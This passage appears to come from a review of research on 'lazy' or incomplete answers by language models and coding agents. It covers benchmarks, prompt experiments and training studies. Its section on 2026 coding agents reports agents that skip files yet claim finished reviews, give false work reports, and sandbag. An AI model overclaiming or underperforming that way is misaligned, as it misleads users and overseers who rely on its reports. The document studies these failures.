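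Aider also tried prompts about being tireless and diligent, but they worked much less well than unified diffs. Emotional appeals, such as telling the model that the user had no hands or would tip $2,000, lowered the scores with both formats. None of the prompts Aider described changed only who the reader appeared to be, so its experiments did not test the conversation claim in isolation.

By contrast, Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026) later found in *Solution or Skeleton?* that open models copied placeholders from the surrounding code when completing a file, but not when answering freely in a chat.

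### Later models on the same tasks

OpenAI described its January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo as more thorough. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that it did worse than the November version with unified diffs but better with SEARCH/REPLACE blocks. Since the models did best with unified diffs, Aider's users had reason to see the update as a step back.

*Refactoring leaderboard*, by Aider's creator Paul Gauthier, later listed the pass rates of 14 combinations of model and format. The table adds the first results from December 2023. A dash means there is no published score.

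| Model | Version | SEARCH/REPLACE blocks | Unified diffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 26% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 20% | 61%, later 50.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | January 2024 | Better than November | 33.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 21.4% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o | First entry | 62.9% | – |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 49.4% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 64.0% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 92.1% | – |

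The November version has two scores for the same snapshot and format, about nine tasks apart. Gauthier does not explain the difference, which could come from chance or from changes in Aider's own software. Either way, it gives a rough idea of how much a score can change when the model stays the same. On the leaderboard, the January version passed 15 fewer tasks than the November version. That gap is larger than nine tasks, but not by enough for a single run to establish that the January version is worse.

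Bad formatting probably doesn't explain the January drop. Gauthier also recorded how often each model used the edit format correctly, which Aider's *Benchmark notes* define as complying with the format specified in the system prompt. The January version did so in 47.2% of tasks and the November version in 39.3%, yet the January version completed fewer tasks, as one would expect if it left out more code. Without a count of lazy comments, this remains an inference.

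Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* calls the April 2024 version the laziest GPT-4 Turbo "by a significant margin". The leaderboard doesn't support this, since the April and January versions are less than half a point apart. On the 133 ordinary exercises, the April version scored 62%, against 63 to 66% for the other GPT-4 models, a gap Aider thought was probably insignificant. It solved small problems about as well as before but did much worse than the November version at copying out long methods, which looks more like a change in behaviour than a loss of ability.

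Scores did not decline steadily across the series. With unified diffs, GPT-4 Turbo dropped once, between November and January, and then stayed level. With SEARCH/REPLACE blocks, the April version did about as well as the November one, and GPT-4o then tripled the score. GPT-4o's August version fell to 49.4%, even though it used the format correctly in 89.9% of tasks, up from 53.9%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 28 points between two versions four months apart.

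These later scores also weaken the case for the conversation claim as a general rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 92.1% of the tasks with the same format that had given GPT-4 Turbo 20%, so a better model did not need whatever help unified diffs gave GPT-4 Turbo. Few people would call Claude less conversational than GPT-4 Turbo, although nobody measured that here.

Gauthier last updated the leaderboard in April 2025, so it includes no models from 2026. That same month, Aider ran a newer benchmark of 225 tasks on a pair of OpenAI models, with o3 planning the changes and GPT-4.1 making the edits. The pair wrote no lazy comments. That is a good result, though this benchmark is a weaker test because it wasn't designed to provoke laziness.

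### Incomplete answers outside code

Lazy answers also occur outside code, but there is less evidence of them. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, the December 2025 study that suggested training for conciseness as a cause, tested GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model with three prompts. The models had to explain several topics in quantum mechanics, list eight to ten problems in aligning AI with human values, and write a 1,000-word essay. They received each prompt first as written, then with an added instruction to be as exhaustive as possible.

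| Model | Task | Words, plain prompt | Words, with added instruction | What the plain answer lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Quantum mechanics | 313 | 552 | 2 of 5 topics |
| GPT-4o | List of problems | 299 | 269 | 3 of 8 items |
| GPT-4o | 1,000-word essay | 326 | 988 | Two-thirds of the length |
| DeepSeek | Quantum mechanics | 152 | 414 | Most expected topics |
| DeepSeek | 1,000-word essay | 130 | 712 | Most of the length |

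The essay results fit the idea of laziness best. GPT-4o first wrote a third of the length the prompt asked for and then, with some encouragement, nearly all of it, so it could have written much more the first time. The list is a counterexample, because the instruction to be exhaustive made the answer slightly shorter.

Three prompts are too few to support the study's conclusion that laziness is "pervasive". The researchers also raised the temperature from 0 to about 0.7 when they added the instruction, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from the effect of more random word choice. The table compares the two kinds of answer only by length, and the researchers gave no coverage scores for the longer answers, which could still miss the same topics. The study does show a handful of clear omissions by two models, but it didn't measure how human-like either model was.

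### Unfinished work by coding agents in 2026

By 2026, much of the concern had moved from chatbots to coding agents, which are models that read files, run commands and edit code on their own over many steps. Recent studies measure several kinds of unfinished work by these agents. The studies offer evidence on how common the problem is and what form it takes, but only indirect evidence on the trade-off, because they do not measure human-likeness.

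The most direct count of placeholder code comes from *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026), which had four very small open models write C++ functions from real requirements documents. The study counted a function as a stub if it was empty, did nothing but print something or return a fixed value, or contained wording such as "TODO" or "in a real implementation". More than a quarter of the functions were stubs. The models filled in many of them over two rounds of repairs using compiler errors, but over 80% of the document sections still had no usable code.

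These models have at most 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and can run on a laptop. They probably wrote many of their stubs because they could not write the actual code, which would not count as laziness. The result therefore provides little evidence about the large models behind commercial agents.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Aider's test, with four stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The researchers emptied functions in real software projects and asked agents to rewrite them. An AI judge then compared each result with the human original and could label it "incomplete" if the agent had left a stub. The study was not designed to measure how often that happened, and its main comparison included only code that passed the project's existing tests, which most stubs would fail.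 Even so, agents that later had to extend the code usually did worse with agent-written code than with human-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points, so a function that is complete in Aider's sense can still be harder to build on. The clearest difference between the two kinds of code was in how they checked inputs and handled errors.

On well-defined coding tasks, some agents do more than they need to, and the extra work can do harm. *Termination Lag* (2026) examined what agents did after producing a correct fix. They kept going, and spent 48 to 63% of their remaining steps checking their work. In 1 to 8% of runs, a later edit broke the fix.

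Results differ on larger, less tidy assignments. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reported on SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from November 2026 that places agents in a simulated software company. Each of its 101 assignments comes with 26 simulated colleagues who hold different and sometimes conflicting requirements. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that show whether a change works, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. It would be wrong to attribute all of these failures to laziness, because an agent that never learns of a requirement from the right colleague has not skipped work it knew about.

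Skipped work is easier to identify when the agent has everything it needs. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relayed a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a user gave Anthropic's Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. It opened 11, then reported that all 80 were done.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested for this systematically. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and used the record of each agent's actions to see which files it had read. They set a lenient standard, counting a file as read if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. All the files together fitted into every model's context window, but the agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

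The stronger models were more thorough. Claude Fable 5 covered every file in 47% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 25%. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6-sol did so in 41% and GPT-5.6-luna in 22%. But when a review was incomplete, stronger models were no more likely to admit it. Across all the models, agents claimed the review was complete in 52.8% of incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%, although the prompt asked them to explain what they had covered.

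Like Aider, Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to bring the behaviour out. Simpler sets of files did not reliably do so, so the rates describe long, demanding reviews. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly reports that models stop early and claim to have finished, mostly on tasks that are large or that a program can't easily check.

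False reports also turn up in everyday work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that agents gave to real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. Not all of these cases involved omitted work. In one session, the agent wrote a database repair that discarded every command it was supposed to run, and reported that the repair would solve the problem.

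The conversation claim is harder to apply to this newer kind of incomplete work. It explains why a model might write "include original method body" to someone who can see the original, and that placeholder at least shows the reader where the gap is. An agent that falsely reports a finished review hides the gap, so a user who trusts the report has no reason to look for it. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents that wrongly claimed to have read everything missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had looked at every file.

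## Experiments on whether models copy human slacking

An agent that skips files and then reports a finished review behaves like a careless employee, but this does not show that it learned the habit from people. Prompt experiments can test this more directly by checking whether a model does less when its prompt evokes people who are slacking, or more when the prompt offers something that makes people work harder, such as money or praise.

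### The December hypothesis

In December 2023, people suggested that ChatGPT had learned to slow down for the holidays. This was plausible partly because providers often put the current date in the system prompt, so the month could affect an answer even if the user didn't mention it.

Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo gives shorter answers when its system prompt says the month is December instead of May. Through OpenAI's API, he repeatedly gave it the same task, which was to write machine-learning code without ready-made libraries, and collected 477 answers for each month. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Lynch reported that the answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a gap of about 5%. If the month made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once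 in four million such tests (p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷).

Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, could not reproduce the result. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports his objection that Lynch's t-test assumes data that follow a bell curve, which the answer lengths did not. Arawjo found no significant difference when he used a test that does not make this assumption. But TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* mentions an independent reproduction of Lynch's result.

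### What Lynch's numbers can support

A very small p-value can accompany a small effect. A t-test divides the gap between two averages by its standard error, which is how much the gap would typically vary by chance. With 477 answers per month, Lynch's p-value corresponds to a ratio of about 5.2, and dividing the gap by that ratio gives a standard error of about 41 characters. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 477/2 gives a standard deviation, which measures how much single answers vary, of about 630 characters.

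The gap between the months was therefore fairly small, at about 0.34 standard deviations. If the lengths roughly follow a bell curve, a random May answer would be longer than a random December answer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the month had no effect. Arawjo also thought the difference was too small for users to notice, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*.

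The failure to reproduce the result is weak evidence too. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a replication but doesn't name who ran it. The replication used 80 answers per month and got a p-value of about 0.089. If Lynch's effect were real, a test of that size would have only a 56% chance of finding it at the usual 5% threshold. The p-value corresponds to a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations, which is close to Lynch's if December's answers were again the shorter ones.

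About 140 answers per month would have raised the chance of finding the effect to 80%. Lynch's test reportedly cost $28, or about 3 cents an answer, so the extra answers would have cost less than $4.

Arawjo's objection to the t-test probably matters less than it seems. With hundreds of answers in each group, the averages follow a bell curve fairly closely even when the individual lengths do not. A few extreme answers could still distort the p-value, but they are unlikely to account for one this small. A rank test on Lynch's own 954 answers would settle the question, because it compares the order of the lengths instead of their averages.

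The design is a bigger problem, because Lynch compared one May prompt with one December prompt on a single task. Given enough answers, almost any two prompts will produce a detectable difference, so the result does not show that December is special. He would have needed to test the other ten months to see whether the answers got shorter towards the holidays or just varied from month to month.

Length is also a poor measure of effort. In the earlier example of a discount on prices, the lazy function is only 21 characters shorter than the full one, although it leaves out the part that mattered. An answer with a complete program and a briefer introduction could easily be 212 characters shorter, and would look much lazier by Lynch's measure. Zaharia suggested to CIO Dive that training text from December might be less detailed than text from May. If so, a model could copy the December style without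 leaving out any of the work.

Even if the effect is real, it explains little of what users complained about. A 5% drop in length would not account for users getting a template instead of 50 lines of code, and the complaints had already begun in November.

### Dates in the prompts of later models

Two studies from 2026 varied the date much more thoroughly, though neither set out to test laziness. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on questions whose answers do not depend on the date, putting each date of 2024 in the system prompt. The gap in scores between a model's best and worst dates still averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice tests and nearly 8 points on school maths problems.

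The best and worst of 366 results will always differ, so the pattern over the year matters more than the range. The team calculated the correlation between date and score for 27 combinations of model and multiple-choice test. The median correlation was 0.02, where 0 means no trend over the year.

A slump limited to December might not show up as a trend over the year, but the team also compared the models with each other. If they had all learned from similar text that people slack off in December, their scores should fall together. For a given date, two models' scores were both above or both below their yearly averages 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. However, a model can leave little out of a multiple-choice answer, so this is better evidence against a general winter decline in quality than against shorter answers.

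The date may matter simply because it changes the text of the prompt. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried six wordings of the system prompt on one Llama model, its scores varied about as much as they did across the dates. They also tested GPT-5.1 during one week of December 2025. Its scores differed by up to 4 points from day to day, but two runs with the same date always gave identical scores.

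Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) also measured answer length in *The Date You Didn't Set*. They gave six open models nine dates between 2024 and 2026 and removed the randomness from word choice. Between two dates, answer length changed by 5 to 27% on average, depending on the model. These figures count both increases and decreases, which would partly cancel out in a comparison of averages like Lynch's. But they show that changing the date can make answers longer or shorter for no seasonal reason.

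Accuracy typically changed by only about 2 points. When the date changed by one day, 4.3% of answers switched between right and wrong. Changing the number of requests that the computer processed together had about the same effect.

The month mattered for some models. January dates changed the output of Llama-3.2-3B five times as much as a typical date did, though that measure does not show whether the answers got worse.

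Llama-3.2-3B lost 20.8 points on an instruction-following test when its prompt gave the date as 28 September 1963. This is the clearest case of a date making a model do less, but the season was not the cause. With other dates from that year, most of the newly wrong answers were refusals, and in a few of them the model questioned the date. The model's standard prompt also gives its knowledge cutoff as December 2023. When Zahran and colleagues changed the cutoff to 1900, the loss shrank to 5.2 points, so the conflict between the two dates probably contributed to the refusals.

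A better test of the December hypothesis would use many dates from every month and count the missing parts of each answer instead of its characters. Neither study did this or included GPT-4 Turbo.

### Tips, threats and encouragement

People often work harder for money, so a model that copies people might do the same. In December 2023, CIO Dive reported that one user got longer responses by promising a tip. But in Aider's tests, promising GPT-4 Turbo $2,000 lowered its coding scores.

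In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested tips and threats on five models from OpenAI and Google. They asked difficult science and engineering questions 25 times each, adding prompts such as a promised tip of a trillion dollars or "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!" Neither tips nor threats had a meaningful overall effect. Of 80 comparisons with the plain prompt, 15 were statistically significant, and 14 of those came from two Gemini models.

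The largest gain, nearly 10 points, came from a story about paying for a mother's cancer treatment, but only with one model on one test. On the same test, both Gemini models scored much lower when given an email threatening to shut the model down, because they replied to the email instead of answering the question.

Meincke and colleagues also found that a prompt could raise a model's score on a single question by 36 points or lower it by 35. Some of these swings are probably noise. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 attempts will differ by 36 points or more in about one comparison in a hundred, and the study allowed thousands of comparisons. In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), the same group had found that politeness helped in some cases and hurt in others.

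Because these were multiple-choice questions, the study shows whether tips make a model more accurate, but not whether they make it leave out less.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used writing tasks, which give a model more room to reduce its effort. They first had seven models choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and ranked the outcomes for each model. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of further choices. Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model's text won, the competition's sponsor would bring about a particular outcome.

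AI judges compared pairs of texts without seeing what the prompt had promised. The table shows how often they preferred the text written under the first condition, excluding ties. A score of 50% means the difference in the prompt had no effect.

| First condition | Second condition | First text preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Winning brings about an outcome the model ranked high | Winning brings about an outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
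| Appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

Promising a model an outcome it had ranked high made no measurable difference to its work, but instructing it to do well did. The instruction also lengthened essays by an average of 17 words and failure reports by an average of 66. The models could therefore do better than they did by default. A person promised an outcome they cared about would probably have tried harder.

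Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that models' effort can be adjusted, at least in writing, but that it responds to instructions and not to rewards. That would count against the explanation that tips and promises fail because models have no effort to adjust.

The "world-class" result fits the mechanism Zaharia described, in which a prompt that evokes an expert leads the model to imitate expert writing. By the same mechanism, a prompt that evokes a careless writer might produce careless text, but the study did not include such a prompt.

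The models showed something closer to reluctance with the harmful causes, writing worse texts for them even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. Zhou and Ackerman compared this to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. But they had picked causes that companies probably train their models to avoid, so safety training is a likelier explanation than copied human slacking.

Pressure may also make a model's work worse. Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, reworded programming requests using eight tactics people use on colleagues, including flattery, offers of favours and pressure. In about 180,000 answers from five open models, pressure was associated with less correct and less secure code. They cite a review of 49 samples of workers, which found that pressure backfires on people too.

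Deaconu and colleagues suggest that demanding language may go with shorter, narrower replies in the training text. A model that cuts corners in response to such language could be imitating that pattern. But an urgent request also implies that the user wants a quick answer, so the model could simply be following the instruction.

### Placeholders copied from the surrounding file

The strongest evidence that models copy placeholders comes from *Solution or Skeleton?*, a study of code completion by Zhang and colleagues. In code completion, a model continues the text of a file. Here the text ended with the name of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and the model had to write the body. The same text could begin a working program or an exercise sheet on which a teacher has left the body for students to write.

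The team counted a model as deferring if the first line of the function body was a placeholder comment, such as "# Your code here", or a stub, which is valid Python that does none of the work. With no other text in the file, 11 of 21 open models began at least 10% of the functions with a placeholder comment.

The team then put one other function above the task. With the discount example, such a file might look like this:

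```python
def count_vowels(text):
    """Count the vowels in text."""
    raise NotImplementedError

def total(prices):
    """Add up prices, with 20 percent off any above 50."""
```

The line `raise NotImplementedError` stops the program with an error if anything calls the unfinished function. When given a file like this, most models wrote the same line as the body of the second function.

The team tested 23 models on 164 standard programming tasks. The table shows the share of tasks on which the median model deferred, depending on the text placed above the task.

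| Text above the task | Deferred |
|---|---|
| Function containing "# Your code here" | 98.4% |
| Function containing `raise NotImplementedError` | 97.0% |
| Finished function | 3.0% |
| Heading typical of an exercise | 61.8% |
| Heading typical of a finished solution | 18.2% |
| Neutral heading | 16.8% |

A single function containing "# Your code here" made 20 of 24 models defer on at least 96% of the tasks. Seed-Coder-8B, which never deferred when given the task alone, deferred on 98.2% of them. When a finished function appeared above the task, all but one of the models deferred on less than 8% of the tasks.

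The headings affected deferral even though they contained no stub to copy. All 23 models deferred more with a heading such as "homework/hw3_starter.py", followed by an instruction to fill in the functions, than with a heading for a finished solution. The median increase was 37.6 points. (The two medians in the table are further apart because the team calculated each one separately.) The models might have been obeying the instruction, so the team also tried headings without one. Changing only "starter" to "solution" in the name of a file in a homework folder lowered deferral by a median of 16.6 points.

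The models did not defer less under headings for finished solutions than under a neutral heading. Signs of an exercise made them write less code, but signs of a careful professional did not make them write more.

The team also examined how the surrounding text takes effect inside three of the models. A model processes text in layers and uses a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier in the text. On tasks where one small model deferred, at layer 18 the start of real code was far more likely than a comment, but from layer 20 the comment was more likely.

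Switching off attention to the stub in the second half of the network removed 55 to 92% of the stub's effect. The headings had their effect mainly through the first half. Models therefore seem to copy nearby text and recognise the type of document through partly separate mechanisms.

Code editors can trigger the same behaviour, because they often use a model to fill a gap in the middle of a file. In one small model, a stub below the gap raised the deferral rate from 1.2% to between 27% and 49%.

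Benchmark prompts can also lead models to copy placeholders. Some prompts in LiveCodeBench, a widely used coding test, end with "# YOUR CODE HERE", and two small models repeated the line in all 67 of their answers. A high count of placeholders on such a test partly reflects the wording of the prompts.

### Document conventions and reluctance to work

These results support one version of the imitation claim, that models copy the form of human documents. Whether they also copy people's reluctance to work is a separate question. A teacher writes "# Your code here" in an exercise to leave a gap for students to fill, not to avoid work. A model that adds another gap may be continuing the exercise correctly, even if the user wanted a program.

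Zhang and colleagues examined 10,000 Python files from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the models with real programmers. About 3% of the functions with descriptions were skeletons, meaning they contained only a stub, and these tended to occur together. A function was a skeleton 12.6% of the time if its file contained another skeleton and 0.4% if it did not.

The team then gave the models the text of real files up to the point where a function's body began. When that text included a skeleton, the median model deferred or left the body empty on 34.5% of the functions, compared with 34.3% for the programmers. Without a skeleton, the models deferred on 1.1%.

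This close match may be partly due to memorisation, since about 40% of the models' first lines were identical to the real ones and many of the files were probably in their training data. The models also sometimes deferred where the programmer had written real code, and a skeleton above the function raised the share of these wrong deferrals from 0.5% to 7.1%.

None of the 23,617 functions in the sample opened with a placeholder comment, but Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B wrote one on 34.8% of the tasks when given each task on its own. The model was therefore not reproducing how often these comments appear in ordinary code. Course exercises are a plausible source, and the sample contained few of them because its makers had removed near-duplicate files. Zhang and colleagues leave open where the comments come from.

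The form of the stubs also suggests copying. The median model repeated the exact stub above the task in at least 93% of cases and almost never used a different one. A model that had picked up a general tendency to put work off could use any stub, and would probably use the one it usually writes.

Task difficulty explained little of the models' behaviour, although people might put off hard tasks more than easy ones. The team estimated how hard a task was for a model by letting it try ten times with a finished function above. In the three models they analysed, estimated difficulty explained 8 to 15% of the variation in the likelihood of a placeholder. Surface features of the prompt, such as the length of the description and the number of examples, explained 33 to 47%.

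The models often put off tasks they could not have solved. When the team blocked placeholder comments on 505 deferred tasks from 20 models, the models wrote a correct program for only 67 (about 13%). Those 67 are clear cases of laziness because the model could do the work. In most of the others, the model would have written faulty code instead of the placeholder.

When the team used a chat format and let the models answer freely, the three models they tested deferred on none of the tasks and usually completed the stubbed function above the task as well. When the team instead began the chat answer with the code from the file and had the model continue it, a stub made two of the models defer on about a third of the tasks. The tendency to defer therefore depended on the model continuing a file rather than answering a request.

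This makes it hard to attribute the complaints about GPT-4 Turbo to the same mechanism, since they mostly concerned free-form chat answers. In Aider's refactoring tasks, the file contained the complete method, so a model that copied its surroundings should have written out the code. The study's full programs also came from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models might behave differently.

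People on programming forums often post only the lines that matter and leave the rest to the reader. A model that has learned this style could write "the rest of your code goes here" without having learned to avoid work. To test this, researchers could word the same request as a forum question and as an order for a finished program, ask for complete code both times, and compare how much code each answer leaves out.

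## Experiments that make models more or less human-like

The training claim is that a chatbot trained to seem more human will do worse at its tasks. Changing a prompt can't test this because it leaves the model itself unchanged. Several teams have trained models to be more or less human-like and then tested what else changed. None set out to study lazy answers, and they did not all mean the same thing by "human-like".

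### Four kinds of human-likeness

These experiments cover four kinds of human-likeness: tone, expressed feelings, predicting human choices and passing as human. A model passes as human if people who chat with it take it for a person.

Making a model more human-like in one way can make it less human-like in another. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) asked 55 people how they had judged which of two chatbots seemed more human, and 17 mentioned answers that were too polite or formal. Training a chatbot to be courteous may therefore make it easier to recognise as a machine. Each experiment tests the training claim only for the kind of human-likeness it changed.

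### Tone and users' preferences

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured tone with a score they named HumT. It uses GPT-2, an old and small language model, to compare how probable a text is after "he said" or "she said" with how probable it is after "it said":

```
HumT(text) = ln( (P("He said" + text) + P("She said" + text)) / P("It said" + text) )
```

Here P is the probability GPT-2 gives to the whole string, and ln is the natural logarithm. The text "Hello!" scores above zero because in GPT-2's training data people say hello far more often than things do. A piece of computer code scores below zero. A score of 0.08 means the two human versions together are about 1.08 times as probable as the "it said" version, since e^0.08 ≈ 1.08.

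HumT's scores broadly matched four student annotators' judgments of which texts sounded human. But it uses only the first 300 characters of a text and measures who seems to be speaking, not whether the answer is complete. It would probably score the lazy discount function and the full one similarly, since both look like code.

Cheng and colleagues applied the score to more than 400,000 examples, mostly from collections that record which of two answers people preferred or, in the case of UltraFeedback, which an AI model preferred. In all five collections, the preferred answers were less human-like on average, but the differences were small. The largest was in PRISM, a collection of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries, where preferred answers averaged 0.04 and the others 0.08, which makes the preferred answers about 4% less human-like. Greetings were an exception. For these, the preferred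 answers were 3% more human-like, though that difference could be due to chance.

People may have been reacting to how much an answer helped rather than to its tone. In one pair of answers that Cheng and colleagues print, a user asks how to make some code asynchronous. The rejected answer is "No problem, I can help you with that!" and the preferred one lists several ways to do it. In another pair, the rejected answer asks for more context and the preferred one explains how to animate an element on a web page. The rejected answers sounded human but helped less, which is the pattern a trade-off would produce. However, the answers in each pair came from different models. In the first pair, the chatty reply came from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama and the useful one from Anthropic's Claude. A weak model may both chat more and help less, without either causing the other.

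User preference is also a different outcome from success at a task, which tests measure. People choosing between two answers usually read them without running the code. They might pick the lazy discount function because it came with a friendly explanation. A correct program sometimes loses because the text around it is long-winded.

To test the effect of changing a model's tone, Cheng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred the less human-like one, a method they called DumT. As a control, they trained another copy on 500 random pairs. The DumT model sounded less human than both the control and the original.

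The DumT model also did better than the original on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a model favours the better of two answers. But the control did about as well as DumT, so the improvement probably came from learning people's preferences in general. An impersonal tone is also an advantage on some of the questions. In one set of maths problems, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. The DumT model did worse than the original on the benchmark's ordinary chat questions, where the better answers tend to be friendlier.

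People who compared answers to 500 prompts preferred DumT's 40% of the time and the original model's 36%, which is not a significant difference. Those who liked DumT found its answers less wordy, and those who liked the original found it more personable. Cheng and colleagues showed that a company can make a chatbot sound less human without making it worse. Because people did not significantly prefer DumT, the experiment did not show that sounding human had made the original worse.

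### Training models to express feelings

In June 2026, a Japanese team ran an experiment that comes much closer to testing the training claim. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) trained five small models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) to write as if they had feelings, intentions and self-awareness.

The team wrote 100 questions, such as "Do you fear death?", and used 90 for training. Each model answered a question several times, and an unchanged copy of that model rated each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it suggested wishes, emotions or an inner point of view. The training then made the higher-rated answers more likely. Afterwards, one model wrote that it felt "a sense of anxiety" about its existence ending. The models still identified themselves as AI when asked.

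Comparing these models with the originals would have been an unfair test, because Ishikawa and colleagues had noticed that extra training on any narrow task generally lowered a model's other scores.

They dealt with this by training a second copy of each model with the same questions, method and starting values, but with the sign of the reward reversed, so that cold, mechanical answers became more likely. Damage from the extra training should affect both copies about equally and cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. The team repeated each pair of runs with five random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, making 50 runs in total.

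The table shows the average difference in percentage points between the two copies. A minus sign means the human-like copy did worse.

| Test | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −1.89 | −0.54 | −0.56 | −1.40 | −0.87 |
| Following instructions | −1.66 | −0.11 | −0.22 | +0.18 | −0.26 |
| Reasoning | +0.34 | −0.72 | −0.24 | +0.20 | +0.31 |
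| Bias, too little information to answer | −1.62 | −0.82 | −0.38 | −3.58 | −0.87 |
| Bias, enough information to answer | +1.52 | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.44 | +0.48 |
| Correct answers, mostly after a user's opinion | +0.78 | +0.21 | +0.45 | +0.28 | +1.57 |

The human-like copies were less truthful in all five cases. The loss varied little between seeds, so it is probably real, but it was always under 2 points. The copies also did worse on questions about social groups when the question lacked the information needed to answer it, and better when that information was included. In a test that usually added a user's opinion to the question, they gave slightly more correct answers.

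The instruction-following result matters most for laziness, because a model that leaves out part of a task has not followed its instructions. Only the smallest of the five models clearly got worse. For the other four, the difference was smaller than the variation between seeds.

The design has two weaknesses. First, subtracting one copy's score from the other's shows how far apart they are, but not which one changed. If reverse training made models more careful about facts, the table would look the same as if human-like training had made them careless. Second, for every model except the smallest, the team chose versions in which the human-like copy had drifted further from the original than the other copy had, because they did not want to make human-like training look better than it was. Some of the small losses may come from that extra drift.

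### Training models to pass as human

Hasan and colleagues studied what makes a chat partner seem human, using transcripts of a Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. They kept 557 games, had an AI model explain how the two conversations in each game differed, and reduced its explanations to a short list of statements. They then had every conversation rated from 1 to 5 on each statement and worked out how much weight each statement should have in separating people from machines. The final score, a weighted sum of the ratings on 16 statements, correctly separated human conversations from machine ones about 77% of the time.

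The statement "Keeps replies brief and casual without over-explaining" has by far the largest weight, 1.37. Raising a conversation's rating on that statement from 2 to 4 adds 2.7 to its score. For comparison, real people scored 3.0 higher than chatbots on average in a separate set of medical conversations. Showing impatience and ending the chat quickly also raises the score, but by much less.

This is the most plausible way that training could cause lazy answers. A model that learns to pass as human by this standard learns to write short replies and explain little. People do the same in small talk, but such replies would be of little use to someone who wants 50 lines of code.

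The team then trained seven models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, to prefer the higher-scoring of two conversations with invented patients. In Qwen2.5-14B, the only model whose traits the team examined in detail, brevity changed the most. To check that people noticed, the team asked 69 participants to play a doctor and chat with two simulated patients at a time. The trained version of Qwen2.5-14B won 61.8% of its comparisons, and the untrained version won 53.6%. Each version had only a little over 200 comparisons, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

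Hasan and colleagues write that they trained the models "without affecting their overall performance", but they report only two benchmarks, both tests of emotional intelligence. On one of these, the three smallest models gained between 4 and 13 points and the four larger ones lost between 0.3 and 2.4. The team acknowledges that these tests do not cover everything the models can do. The experiment therefore found no overall loss, but it tested only skills that the training was unlikely to harm. The paper reports no results for long answers or code, where a habit of brevity could do the most harm.

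### Training models to be warm

Of the changes tested in these experiments, making models warmer reduced their usefulness the most. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 conversations that users had shared publicly and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a more caring and informal style. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging from a Llama with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, and then tested the models with questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

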